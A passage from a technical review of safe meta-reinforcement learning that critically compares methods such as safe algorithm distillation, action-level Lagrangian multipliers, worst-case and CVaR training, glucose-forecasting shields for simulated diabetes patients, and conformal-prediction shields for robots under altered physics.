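Nor is a history sufficient. Safe AD has one, and its cost still rose in Ant and did not fall with Point and Car.

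A researcher could test the explanation directly by erasing SCARED's history after every episode and changing nothing else, or by giving SafeMeta's policy a history as input while keeping its parameter updates. Xiong and colleagues combined history with gradient updates on tasks without costs. The updates greatly improved two agents that take history as input on unfamiliar tasks, so the two ways of adapting may work best together.

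### Tuning and training data

Moeini and colleagues tuned the settings of all three baselines and gave safe AD more resources than SCARED. In the dark room, safe AD used about 4 million steps of interaction and 25 million parameters, compared with 1 million steps and 6 million parameters for SCARED.

Safe AD trained on far fewer tasks than SCARED, with only eight per environment according to Kwon and colleagues. SCARED moved to a new room after every 50 episodes, which took at most 1,500 steps, so it saw more than 650 rooms in a million steps. By the generator's formula, around 120 of these would have had a goal on the outermost ring, compared with one or two of safe AD's eight. The test rooms were therefore much less familiar to safe AD, and its weaker results may reflect the number of training tasks more than the method.

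Safe AD takes a target return as well as a budget as input, and the targets it was given at test time may also have hurt its performance. The published rule sets the target between 0.1 and 1. That range suits the dark room, where the maximum return is 1, but it is very low for HalfCheetah and Ant, where SCARED earns around 250, unless the program rescaled the returns. The original safe AD had a negative return in every episode of both tasks, and it never incurred any cost in HalfCheetah. For the shielding experiments, Kwon and colleagues raised the top target in these tasks to 200. In November 2026, the group retrained distillation agents with more tasks and a different teacher, and these agents had positive returns in both tasks (see "Excessive caution and the cost of avoiding violations").

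The gradient-based baselines' networks have 205,510 parameters in total. Moeini and colleagues describe this as comparable to SCARED, but they report about 6 million parameters for SCARED. The baselines' listed batch sizes are 500 to 1,500 steps. If every update used a fresh batch, each update would take at least 17 dark-room episodes, and the baselines would have had much more experience of each test room than SCARED did.

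### How much performance the shift costs

SCARED reached the goal in about 62% of dark-room episodes with edge-heavy layouts, but there is no matching figure for new rooms with the centre-heavy layouts used in training. Without one, it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the unfamiliar layout. A 95% success rate in those rooms would mean that the shift hurt performance substantially, while a 65% rate would mean that it had almost no effect. Cost needs the same comparison, and could even be lower in the test rooms because their first few cells are clearer.

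The closest thing to a matched score comes from an ablation in which Moeini and colleagues tracked the agent's estimated value in 250 training rooms and its actual return in ten test rooms during training. The difference between the two does not measure a drop in performance, because the estimated value is a prediction of return, not a measured one.

New centre-heavy rooms would also be an imperfect reference, because goals near the start are easier to reach. A second agent, trained on edge-heavy rooms and tested on new ones, would show how well an agent can do in the test rooms when it is familiar with their type of layout. The differences in return and violations between that agent and SCARED would measure the effect of unfamiliarity.

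No outside group appears to have published results for SCARED on the centre-to-edge rooms. The re-run's four authors all worked on the original study and used its implementation, so the re-run shows that the group can reproduce its own method under somewhat different settings. Li and colleagues work separately, but their test tasks come from the training distribution. The tests by Cho and Sun and by Luo and colleagues go outside the training range, but they use other methods and other kinds of change. Moeini and colleagues have released the benchmark, and the dark room takes only about a million steps of training, so repeating the experiment with both reference scores would take little effort or compute.

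## Excessive caution and the cost of avoiding violations

An agent can lower its violation rate by doing less. To tell whether a safety method achieves more than this, researchers need the violation rate, the excess cost and the return from the same test runs. The November 2026 distillation paper by Kwon and colleagues reports all three for five environments adapted from the benchmark of Moeini and colleagues.

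As in that benchmark, the test tasks for the dark room, Point and Car are out of distribution, while those for HalfCheetah and Ant are unseen but in distribution. The dark room is larger than before, a 13 × 13 grid with 50 obstacles.

### A teacher that searches and then exploits

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) showed that, when only reward matters, a distilled agent can learn from less data than the algorithm it imitates. But the agent can learn only behaviour that its training histories contain. The original safe AD learned from PPO-Lagrangian, whose histories show a policy improving under one cost limit. They do not show how to search a hidden room at low cost, or what to do when little of the budget is left.

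Kwon and colleagues therefore wrote a teacher by hand. It receives the same observations as the student. It searches until it finds the hidden task, then switches to an expert policy that makes the best use of what the search found.

In the dark room, the searching teacher tries a new move from its current cell with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × (remaining budget / 15),

and otherwise waits. After two waits in a row it has to try one. With 15 collisions left it tries a new move at every step, with 3 left about every 2.2 steps, and with none left about every 2.7 steps. Waiting reduces the number of collisions per episode only by reducing the number of moves, since each new move is as risky as before. What does make the search safer is that the teacher never repeats a move that caused a collision. Once it has found the goal, it takes the shortest path it knows to be clear.

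In the speed-limit tasks, the teacher starts slowly and speeds up every 25 steps, as long as the budget is enough for another attempt. The first cost shows that it has passed the limit, and the teacher then narrows down where the limit lies. If the remaining budget allows, it deliberately runs at a speed that incurs some cost, because unspent budget adds no reward.

Half of the training histories come from a strong expert and half from a weak one that earns roughly half as much reward. The teacher with the strong expert went over budget in 5% of its dark-room episodes and 13% of its Car episodes, and the teacher with the weak expert went over in 33% of its Car episodes. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would therefore still go over budget in some episodes.

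The group also varied the budget between histories, drawing it at random from 1 to 15 in the dark room instead of always using 15. With a fixed budget, the student's training data includes small remaining budgets only after the teacher has hit something. Varied budgets raised safe AD's dark-room return by 0.17 and lowered its violation rate by 8.5 percentage points. In Point and Car they nearly doubled the return, though safe AD's costs rose slightly. Part of the gain may come from matching the test, which also draws budgets from the whole range.

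### One update of A-Lag

A-Lag, short for action-level Lagrangian, adds a small output layer to safe AD's network. This layer predicts the immediate cost ĉ(a) of each action a, on a scale where 1 is the standard deviation of the step cost in the training data. During the test, the agent adjusts its action probabilities:

new probability of a ∝ original probability of a × e^(−λ ĉ(a)).

The multiplier λ starts at 0, so the agent begins with its original policy. After each episode,

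new λ = λ + η × (episode cost − budget) / largest budget,

and the program keeps the result between 0 and a maximum λ_max. In the dark room η and λ_max are both 1, and the largest budget is 15.

Suppose the budget is 5 and the robot has 11 collisions in its first episode. Then λ rises to (11 − 5)/15 = 0.4. If the robot was equally likely to make two moves with predicted costs of 2 and 0, the probability of the riskier one falls from 50% to 31%. If the next episode has 2 collisions, λ drops to 0.4 + (2 − 5)/15 = 0.2, and the probability of the riskier move rises to 40%.

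The rule makes caution last longer when the budget is small. An episode can lower λ by at most the budget divided by 15, so with a budget of 1, undoing an increase of 0.4 takes at least six episodes without a collision. With a budget of 15, one is enough. In the speed-limit tasks the budget can be 0, and then λ can never fall.

Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed history, raising λ cannot raise the expected predicted cost of the next action. The actual cost of an episode can still rise, because different actions lead to different histories and the prediction covers only the next step. They also limited the loss of return in advance by setting λ_max for each environment to the largest value they tried that kept return on training tasks above 75% of its value without the multiplier. The loss could be larger or smaller on unfamiliar layouts.

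### Return, violation rate and excess cost together

Each cell in the table gives the final return, the violation rate and the excess cost, averaged over three training runs. The return covers the last three episodes, and the other two measures cover all episodes. In Point and Car, the return is the success rate. In the dark room it can exceed 1, apparently because the robot can stay on the goal and keep collecting reward. The column "λ = 0" is A-Lag with its multiplier set to zero, and CDT is the Constrained Decision Transformer.

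| Environment | Test tasks | Safe AD | A-Lag, λ = 0 | A-Lag | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | out of distribution | 0.89; 22.9%; 0.60 | 0.88; 20.9%; 0.54 | 0.83; 18.0%; 0.39 | 0.01; 10.8%; 0.43 |
| Point | out of distribution | 0.17; 13.9%; 4.2 | 0.16; 13.9%; 4.2 | 0.16; 13.7%; 3.9 | 0.33; 19.5%; 8.5 |
| Car | out of distribution | 0.49; 20.7%; 5.8 | 0.51; 20.1%; 5.7 | 0.46; 16.4%; 4.0 | 0.47; 27.0%; 9.5 |
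| HalfCheetah | same range | 207; 12.3%; 2.5 | 221; 18.2%; 2.2 | 219; 15.8%; 2.0 | 285; 23.9%; 20.2 |
| Ant | same range | 351; 35.6%; 2.2 | 289; 21.0%; 1.6 | 286; 18.4%; 2.2 | 387; 36.4%; 40.5 |

In Ant, A-Lag went over budget in 18.4% of episodes, about half as often as safe AD. But its violating episodes overshot by about 12 on average, compared with 6 for safe AD, so the average excess cost across all episodes was about the same. If harm is proportional to the cost above budget, A-Lag did about as much harm as safe AD while earning an 18% lower return.

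The multiplier explains little of that 18% drop in return. The return was already down to 289 with the multiplier off, and turning it on lowered the return by less than 1%. Safe AD and A-Lag train their policies in the same way, so a difference at λ = 0 can come from chance variation between training runs. The multiplier made violations rarer but larger, lowering the violation rate by 2.6 percentage points and raising the excess cost from 1.6 to 2.2.

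The comparison with λ = 0 therefore better shows how much return A-Lag loses by being cautious. On unfamiliar layouts, the multiplier lowered the return by 5% in the dark room and 9% in Car. It also lowered the violation rate by 3 to 4 percentage points and the excess cost by nearly a third. The loss in return and the gain in safety were both modest, and about one episode in six still exceeded the budget. In Point, success rates were so low for every method that the small differences mean little.

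Adjusting λ from episode to episode may also matter less than having a penalty at all. In the dark room, a fixed λ of 0.3 gave the same return, with a violation rate of 19.0% and an excess cost of 0.46.

The comparison with safe AD also depends on the training data. Kwon and colleagues retrained A-Lag and safe AD in each environment with five proportions of strong-expert histories, and A-Lag had the lower mean cost in only 16 of the 25 combinations. They did not compare A-Lag with SCARED or their own shield, which predicts future costs as well as immediate ones (see "Fallback policies and action filters").

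### Telling caution from incompetence

CDT almost never found the goal in the dark room, although safe AD and A-Lag did so in the same rooms with the same budgets. Its low violation rate there was not a sign of care. It averaged 2.1 collisions per episode and still exceeded its budget in 10.8% of episodes, by about 4 each time, which is more than the other two methods overshot. A robot that was merely too cautious would have had few collisions. CDT's robot moved around and hit things without getting anywhere. (The version in the study also differs from the original CDT, which receives the target return and budget at every step, and the group did not tune it separately.)

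A sweep over budgets can help in less obvious cases. The figures below are invented. The second column gives the best return a planner could achieve within the budget, given full information about the room.

| Budget | Best safe policy for the known room | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Both agents have an average return of 0.5, so they look the same in a table that pools the budgets. P matches the planner when the budget is large, so it has the necessary skill and loses reward because of how it behaves under tight budgets. Q stays at 0.5 even when collisions hardly matter, so it lacks skill. If P has only two collisions with a budget of 10, it could have searched further. If Q has four collisions at every budget, it is ignoring the budget and will exceed the smallest one.

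The planner comparison is possible when the task is small enough to solve exactly. Ni and Kamgarpour used it in their 7 × 7 grid, where they used linear programming to compute the best feasible policy for each noise level. Every algorithm they tested stayed within the constraint, so the regret they measured is reward the agent could have earned safely if it had known the task.

In a dark room, however, the planner has an unfair advantage over P because it has a map and P does not. The teacher of Kwon and colleagues is a fairer reference, since it has no map either. If the teacher earned more reward than the student in the same test rooms, with no more violations, the student would have missed reward it could have earned with the same information. The gap between planner and teacher would then be an upper limit on the reward lost by not knowing the room, since a better teacher might close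 some of that gap.

The group did not run the teacher under the test conditions, and the published results pool runs with different budgets. A budget sweep would need no new experiments, because the group could sort the existing dark-room test runs by budget. Each method has 1,440 of these runs (15 runs in each of 32 rooms for each of three trained models), with budgets drawn at random.

The retraining experiment gives partial evidence about missed reward. Training A-Lag only on the strong expert's histories raised its HalfCheetah return from 219 to 386. Its violation rate barely changed, from 15.8% to 16.2%, although it trained on half as many histories. In Ant, the return rose from 286 to 391 while the mean cost fell from 4.1 to 3.0. The agent could therefore have earned much of the reward missing from the main results at similar or lower cost, and it missed that reward because half of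 its training examples came from a weak expert. In the dark room, the return also rose, from 0.83 to 0.98, but the violation rate rose from 18.0% to 21.4%, so some of the gain may have come from taking more risk.

### Worst-case training as a source of caution

A-Lag becomes cautious in response to costs during the test. An agent can also be too cautious from the start because its designer required a single policy to be safe on every training task.

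Suppose a robot has to cross a floor that may be dry or slippery, and its expected cost must be at most 3. A short route gives a return of 10, with an expected cost of 1 on the dry floor and 8 on the slippery one. A long route gives a return of 6, with a cost of 0 on both. The robot can choose at random between the routes at the start of each episode.

| Training requirement | Chance of short route | Return, dry | Cost, dry | Return, slippery | Cost, slippery |
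|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe on each floor, with the floor known | 100% dry, 37.5% slippery | 10 | 1 | 7.5 | 3 |
| One policy, safe on both floors | 37.5% | 7.5 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| One policy, safe on average | 67% | 8.7 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 5.3 |

The policy that is safe on both floors uses barely a tenth of the cost limit on the dry floor and loses a quarter of the return available there. A policy that only has to meet the limit on average across the two floors recovers about half of that loss but exceeds the limit on the slippery floor. The robot has to find out which floor it is on and adapt to get the best safe return on both.

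A policy that is cautious on the training floors can also still exceed the cost limit on a new one. On ice, where the short route costs 24, the policy that is safe on both training floors has an expected cost of 9, three times the limit. The designer could add ice to the training tasks, but then the robot could take the short route only one time in eight, and its return would fall to 6.5 on every floor, including the dry one.

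Ni and Kamgarpour's safe policy π_s gives up reward in the same way on their less noisy grids, and their algorithm regains it by gradually mixing in a less cautious candidate policy.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, train a single policy that does not adapt to maximise its worst-case return while satisfying its constraints under every transition rule in a chosen set. In their grid world, the shortest path can violate the constraint when the floor is slippery, but a longer path is safe even in the worst case. Their method found safe behaviour there, while a version without the worst-case requirement could break the constraint.

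This formulation takes the worst case separately for return and for each constraint, so the policy may guard against a combination that no real floor has, such as the lowest return of one floor with the highest cost of another. Ma and colleagues also prove that penalty weights can fail here. In an ordinary constrained problem, under mild conditions, some weight on cost gives the same best value as the constraint itself, but they construct a worst-case problem with two states where no weight does. Their algorithm therefore works on the constraints directly, without a multiplier.

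Robust training tends to help when conditions change. *RobustRLlib* (2026) compares 14 robust algorithms with 6 standard algorithms over 220 altered versions of its environments. The robust algorithms scored higher at every level of change, although both groups got worse as the changes grew. The scores are for ordinary policies, not meta-trained agents, so they do not measure constraint violations during adaptation.

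### Choosing how robust to be

A designer can choose an objective between the average task and the worst one. In *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) maximise the average return on the worst share α of tasks, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and let the user set α. With 100 tasks and α = 0.05, this is the average over the five tasks with the lowest returns. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 only the worst task counts. They argue against training only for the worst task because some bad outcomes are unavoidable. If one patient will die under any treatment, maximising the worst outcome gives no guidance on how to treat the others.

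Their algorithm, RoML, tracks which training tasks currently give low returns and samples those more often. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a similar objective biases the usual estimates of how to improve the policy, because the set of worst episodes shifts as the policy changes. Greenberg and colleagues prove that this bias disappears in meta-learning, because the worst cases there are tasks and the policy doesn't affect how often each task occurs.

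In one test of RoML, an agent can reach its goal by a short bridge over an abyss or by a longer path around it. Rain makes the bridge slippery, and the agent does not know how heavily it is raining. VariBAD learned to take the bridge and occasionally fell. With α = 0.01, RoML took the long path, which raised the return in the worst weather and kept the average return competitive.

In simulated running and walking tasks, RoML improved the return on the worst 5% of tasks in all 18 experiments, but it improved the average return in only 5 of them. Greenberg and colleagues accept this tradeoff, and give the example of a car that drives more cautiously than necessary on some roads.

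The RoML experiments did not measure any constraint, and low return is an unreliable guide to danger. In a dark room, a distant goal across an empty floor may give a low return, while a nearby goal behind a few obstacles gives a higher return and more collisions. RoML would then train more on the harmless room. For a safety limit, it would make more sense to oversample the tasks where the agent exceeds the limit by the most. The low-return tasks that RoML oversamples also come from the training distribution, so RoML does not directly prepare an agent for tasks outside it.

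Later work has mostly tried to find the hard tasks with less computation. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) trains a small model to predict how difficult a task will be, so the designer can screen many candidates without running the agent on them. On a HalfCheetah test with varied body mass, the method's average return was about 10% higher than RoML's, and its return on the worst tasks was also higher. *Fast and Robust* (2025) builds on this approach and also accounts for the diversity of the selected tasks.

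Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* that such predictions are always one training step out of date because the agent changes after each update. Their model instead predicts each task's difficulty after the update. In a two-legged walking task with varied target speeds, their method's return on the worst 10% of tasks was −1.5, compared with −27.9 for the 2025 method and −34.2 for ordinary training.

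In their results on a simulated lunar landing task, an earlier robust training method that concentrates on the hardest tasks scored 97 on the worst 10%, while ordinary training scored 186. Poor results after robust training may therefore be due to failed learning rather than caution. Wen and colleagues report only returns, as do the published comparisons with RoML, so it is unknown whether any of these gains would hold under a limit on costs.

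All these methods fix the degree of robustness before the test, but Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) choose it during the test in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*. They train several agents, each for the worst distribution of tasks within a certain distance ε of the training distribution. Setting ε to 0 gives ordinary meta-training. For larger values, a learned model generates imaginary tasks beyond the training range. At test time, the program treats the agents as arms of a bandit problem and tries them on new tasks, using Thompson sampling to favour those that have received more reward so far.

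Their simplified theory shows how too much robustness slows an agent's search for familiar goals. The agent looks for a hidden goal and succeeds if it ends an episode there, so the expected number of episodes is one divided by the probability of ending on the goal cell. Suppose a room has 100 cells and the training goals were all among the ten central ones. An agent that ends 90% of its episodes in the central cells, spread evenly within each region, needs about 11 episodes to find a central goal but 900 to find an outer one. An agent that searches the whole room evenly needs 100 episodes for any goal, which makes it nine times faster on outer goals but nine times slower on central ones.

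Ajay and colleagues ran experiments on four simulated robot tasks, with test tasks inside and outside the training range. Choosing ε during the test worked better than fixing it in advance. The agent with the largest ε did poorly when the shift was small, which they describe as conservative behaviour. On shifted tasks, their method matched or outperformed three standard meta-learning agents, and its lead grew with the size of the shift.

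They measured only rewards. Although their objective is called "conservative", they point out that it makes an agent explore more widely, whereas standard robust training makes it act more cautiously. In a room full of invisible obstacles, a wider search means more collisions. An agent trained this way could be better at finding unfamiliar goals but worse at staying within its budget.

The selection procedure would also have to change to respect a budget. It uses 250 trials of several episodes each and chooses between agents by return alone, so it may repeatedly run an agent that exceeds the budget. A designer could borrow Ni and Kamgarpour's rule, starting with the most cautious agent and moving to less cautious ones only as fast as the measured constraint values allow. This would require the most cautious agent to be safe on the new task.

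## Tests on unseen patients, altered physics and changing conditions

The centre-to-edge benchmark changed where the hazards were. Other studies change the hidden dynamics, such as a patient's response to insulin or a robot's mass and friction.

### One training patient and nine others

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents to advise simulated people with diabetes. Every five minutes the agent can recommend a meal and a bolus (a single dose of insulin). It observes a noisy glucose reading, the amounts of insulin and carbohydrate still being absorbed, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal, but not the patient's insulin sensitivity or absorption rates.

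The simulator models ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults, and covers three settings: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. The group trained eight safe-learning algorithms separately for each setting and age group. Each agent trained only on patient 1 of its age group, for 5 million steps, or about 47 simulated years. The test used patients 2 to 10 and lasted seven days.

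The main measure is time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A second measure, the risk index, is close to 0 at about 112 mg/dL and rises to about 7.7 at either end of the range. The group's examples of safe control are a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, unseen patients |
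|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The first seven algorithms met both targets on the training patients but missed both on the unseen ones. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, and the average drop was about 10 points, or two and a half hours a day. PCPO never learned the task, so its results can't be used to assess generalisation.

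Part of the gap may exist because patients 2 to 10 are harder to treat than patient 1. An agent trained and tested on patient 7 would show how much control that patient's body allows, but the published results include no such comparison. The test results also use clinical measures and don't give a violation rate in the CMDP sense, which would be the share of episodes that exceeded the per-episode cost limit of 100 enforced in training.

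Each of these agents was trained on a single patient and its parameters were then fixed, so none of them is meta-trained. The benchmark therefore shows the problem that safe meta-learning is meant to solve, but doesn't test whether safe meta-learning solves it. Kwon and colleagues left safe meta-learning methods out of the comparison, and they object that adapting by parameter updates takes a lot of interaction and may harm the patient in the process. A direct test would be to meta-train an agent on nine adults, then test it on the tenth adult and on a child.

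### A shield that forecasts glucose

The group's remedy keeps the policy and adds a shield that forecasts glucose up to two hours ahead. The forecaster contains several networks, each of which produces a candidate curve of future glucose changes. The forecast is a weighted sum of these curves,

forecast = w₁G₁ + … + w_K G_K,

and the program chooses the weights w that best fit the patient's recent data, with a small penalty for large weights. Fitting them takes one least-squares calculation and no retraining.

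The shield behaves differently at different glucose levels:

- Below 60 mg/dL it pushes the agent towards a rescue meal of about 15 grams of carbohydrate and away from any insulin, without consulting the forecast.
- From 60 up to 80 it pauses the forecast check and lets the policy decide. Small amounts of noise made the shield over-react in this zone and recommend rescue meals again and again.
- At 80 or above it forecasts the result of the policy's likeliest doses, each combined with every meal size. It penalises any combination whose forecast drops below 80 or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat under 180.

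The penalty subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from an action's score on a logarithmic scale. Even the smallest penalty divides the action's odds by about 150, but the action remains possible.

The pause still leaves a risk that the patient could receive a small dose at 70 to 80 without a forecast. The simulator rejects insulin whenever the sensor reads below 70, including at 65, when the patient is already too low. Between 70 and 180, another rule in the shield discourages all but the two lowest dose settings.

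For type 2 patients with a pump, the shield raised time in range by 14.2 percentage points with PPO-Lagrangian, to 93.0%, and by 13.5 points with CPO, to 95.1%. These are the two largest gains among 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes setting. The average gain was 5.6 points, and two combinations got slightly worse. Excluding PCPO, the average gain was about 6 points, compared with the 10 points that the algorithms had lost on unseen patients. The published tables show the shield only on unseen patients, so part of this gain could be a general improvement that would also occur on the training patients.

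The group also tried a shield with fixed rules, similar to the safety features of commercial pumps. It suspends insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces a dose when glucose is above 250 and little insulin is still active. The results below are for type 1 patients.

| Policy and shield | Time in range | Risk index | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no shield | 81.7% | 4.8 | 12.4% | 0.3% |
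| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 6.0 | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO, forecasts | 86.9% | 3.2 | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, no shield | 78.7% | 5.5 | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, fixed rules | 73.2% | 9.4 | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, forecasts | 85.8% | 3.9 | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The forecasting shield did better on both overall measures, but the fixed rules prevented more low-glucose events, which are the more acute danger. However, a dose forced by the rules can lower glucose too far and trigger a rescue meal, which raises it again.

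The forecasting shield uses a threshold of 80 mg/dL, which leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit of 70. A theorem shows that if, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never exceeds the true glucose by more than this margin over the forecast period, then any action that passes the shield's check keeps glucose at 70 or above over that period with probability at least 1 − α.

The group set the margin at roughly twice the forecaster's root-mean-square error of 4.4 on held-out data. On unseen test data, however, the mean absolute error was about 30 for children, 16 for adolescents and 13 for adults with type 1 diabetes, and around 20 for both groups of children with type 2. The average error therefore exceeded the margin in five of the nine groups. Only overestimates matter for the theorem, but unless nearly all of these errors were underestimates, α has to be large and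 the guarantee is weak. The shield can still help in practice, because a biased forecast may rank the doses correctly.

Fitting the weights to each patient reduced the error by only 1% to 10%, compared with using one fixed set of weights per diabetes setting. The fixed weights were averages over the test patients, so this comparison slightly understates the benefit of fitting. The shield's benefit probably comes mostly from looking ahead rather than from adapting to each patient.

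In a further test, the shield still added 2 to 5 points of time in range when simulated patients followed only half of the recommendations. Kwon and colleagues picked the best penalty for that test after seeing the results, which makes the shield look better than it otherwise would. They acknowledge that unannounced meals and acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. The shield also increased evaluation time from 2 to 11 seconds to 84 to 434 seconds, which is tolerable for a decision every five minutes but not for a moving robot.

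### Altered gravity, mass and friction

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses a faster forecaster related to this one on simulated robots. The Point and Car robots have to reach a goal, press a button, push an object or move around a circle. At the start of each episode, the simulator multiplies gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors that the robot cannot observe. In training, these factors lie between 0.3 and 1.7.

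The forecaster is a function encoder. It predicts the next state from the current state s and action a as

predicted next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a).

The functions g are neural networks, trained on a million steps of recorded movement under varied physics and then frozen. During an episode, the program fits the coefficients b to the transitions it has just observed. It also passes b to the policy as a description of the current physics. This is task inference, as in PEARL, but with a least-squares fit instead of a trained encoder.

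A fit of this kind can give values outside the training range. Suppose a sliding robot's next speed is b times its current speed, and b was between 0.5 and 0.9 on all the training floors. If the robot slows only from 1 to 0.98 in one step on ice, the fit gives b = 0.98 from that step alone. The Bayesian robot with two known floors could not do this, because its predictions were always averages of the predictions for those two floors.

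The fit fails when the new physics has a different form. Suppose drag grows with the square of speed, so that the next speed is v − 0.1v². A robot moving at speed 1 will fit b = 0.9. At speed 4 it will predict a next speed of 3.6, but the true next speed is 2.4. Neural networks can represent far more than this one-term model, but they too have only learned the kinds of motion in their training data.

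The shield does nothing while the robot is well clear of hazards. Closer in, it samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each leads, and gives each a score:

score = predicted distance to the nearest hazard − required distance − 2Γ.

Γ is an allowance for prediction error. The score subtracts it twice because the predicted positions of both the robot and the hazard may be wrong. If the predicted distance is 0.5, the required distance is 0.2 and Γ is 0.1, the score is 0.1 and the action passes. If Γ is 0.2, the score is −0.1 and the action fails. The shield picks at random among the best actions with positive scores. If no action has a positive score, it takes the one with the highest score, which may still be unsafe.

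### Conformal prediction and what a shift does to it

Γ comes from conformal prediction, a method for turning past errors into a limit on the next one. Suppose the next prediction error and 99 past ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the 98th smallest past error is at least 98%. Using that past error as Γ gives a failure rate of at most 2%, the rate the group chose. The argument needs no other assumption about the distribution of the errors.

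This assumption fails under unfamiliar physics. Suppose the errors on training floors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 cm, so that Γ is about 0.98 cm. If the errors on an unfamiliar floor are spread evenly between 0 and 2 cm, the limit holds only 49% of the time, and the calculation does not detect the change.

Kwon and colleagues partly address the problem by collecting the errors afresh in each episode, so that they reflect the physics of that episode. The shield therefore runs without the margin for the first 100 steps, when the robot has the least information. The errors are still not exchangeable, because the robot keeps moving into new situations and the shield changes how the robot acts in them.

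They therefore use an adaptive version, which the statisticians Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021. It keeps a working failure rate r, sets Γ so that a share r of past errors exceed it, and corrects r after every step:

new r = r + η(δ − m),

where δ is the target rate, m is 1 if the last error exceeded Γ and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With δ = 0.02 and η = 0.05, a miss lowers r by 0.049 and so widens the margin, while a success raises r by 0.001. It takes 49 successes to offset one miss, which holds the long-run rate of misses at 2%. If r falls to zero the margin becomes infinite, and no further miss is possible until r recovers. The long-run rate therefore holds for any sequence of errors, including those from unfamiliar physics.

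But this is a weaker guarantee than the original. It applies to the average over many steps, and over 1,000 steps with these settings the rate could still be as high as about 4%. The misses could also all happen in the few moments when the robot is next to a hazard.

The theorem in the paper assumes the stronger version, that each prediction stays within Γ with probability at least 1 − δ. It then bounds the long-run share of steps with a violation by

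δ + ε(1 − δ),

where ε is the long-run share of steps at which no action passes the check. With δ = 2% and ε = 5%, the bound is 6.9%. The adaptive guarantee supports nearly the same result on its own. A violation requires either a miss or a step with no acceptable action, so simple addition gives 7%.

However, nothing limits ε. When unfamiliar physics makes the predictions less accurate, the adaptive rule widens Γ, fewer actions pass, and ε rises. Failures that the rule removes from the first term can therefore reappear in the second. A steadily widening margin might at least serve as a warning (see "Detecting that a task is unfamiliar").

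### Results outside the training range

In the out-of-range tests, each factor was between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5. The group combined the shield with a training penalty that steers the policy away from actions with high expected cost. In the published plots, this combination came close to the goal of high return and few violations in every task. CPO and Saute, a method that tracks the remaining safety budget, kept violations low by giving up return. The other algorithms were inconsistent.

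The competing algorithms received the true values of the hidden factors, which the paper treats as an upper limit on what any agent could infer from its history. This assumption is doubtful outside the training range, since a network that has never received a friction factor of 2.5 has not learned how to respond to it. Even within that range, algorithms given the true values had a higher total cost during training on the Point robot when the physics varied between episodes (38.4) than when it was fixed (18.0).

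Most of these tests also changed the layout, because the group added two hazards to every task except the circle. The clearest evidence about physics comes from the circle task and from a separate experiment with HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner. The runner had a speed limit, no obstacles and 14 hidden factors, including limb lengths and motor strengths. The factors ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 in training, and from 0.4 to 0.7 or 1.3 to 1.6 in testing. The shielded agent again balanced return and violations better than RCPO, the algorithm it was built on, even though RCPO received the true factors.

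The reported numbers for the training conditions show less consistent improvement than the plots do. They cover eight combinations of robot and task, each tested with four settings for the number of sampled actions. Adding the shield and the training penalty lowered the violation rate in 24 of these 32 cases with PPO-Lagrangian and in 19 with RCPO. The biggest improvement was for the Point robot on the circle, where PPO-Lagrangian's rate fell from 13.4% of steps to between 2.0% and 4.3%. With the Car robot heading for a goal, the rate rose slightly in all four cases. Each result averages only three training runs, so many of the small differences could be due to chance.

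The method is at least practical. It lengthened an episode's running time by 5% to 45% and ran the full check on 7% to 29% of steps.

### Conditions that keep changing

In these robot experiments, the physics changed between episodes, and the agent had to work out the new physics from its observations. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, had already illustrated this problem with a hospital robot that must bring a patient medicine without touching them, and must quickly learn how that patient moves.

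Their method, CASRL, meta-learns a model of the dynamics in two parts:

next state = prior model(s, a) + correction(s, a, recent experience).

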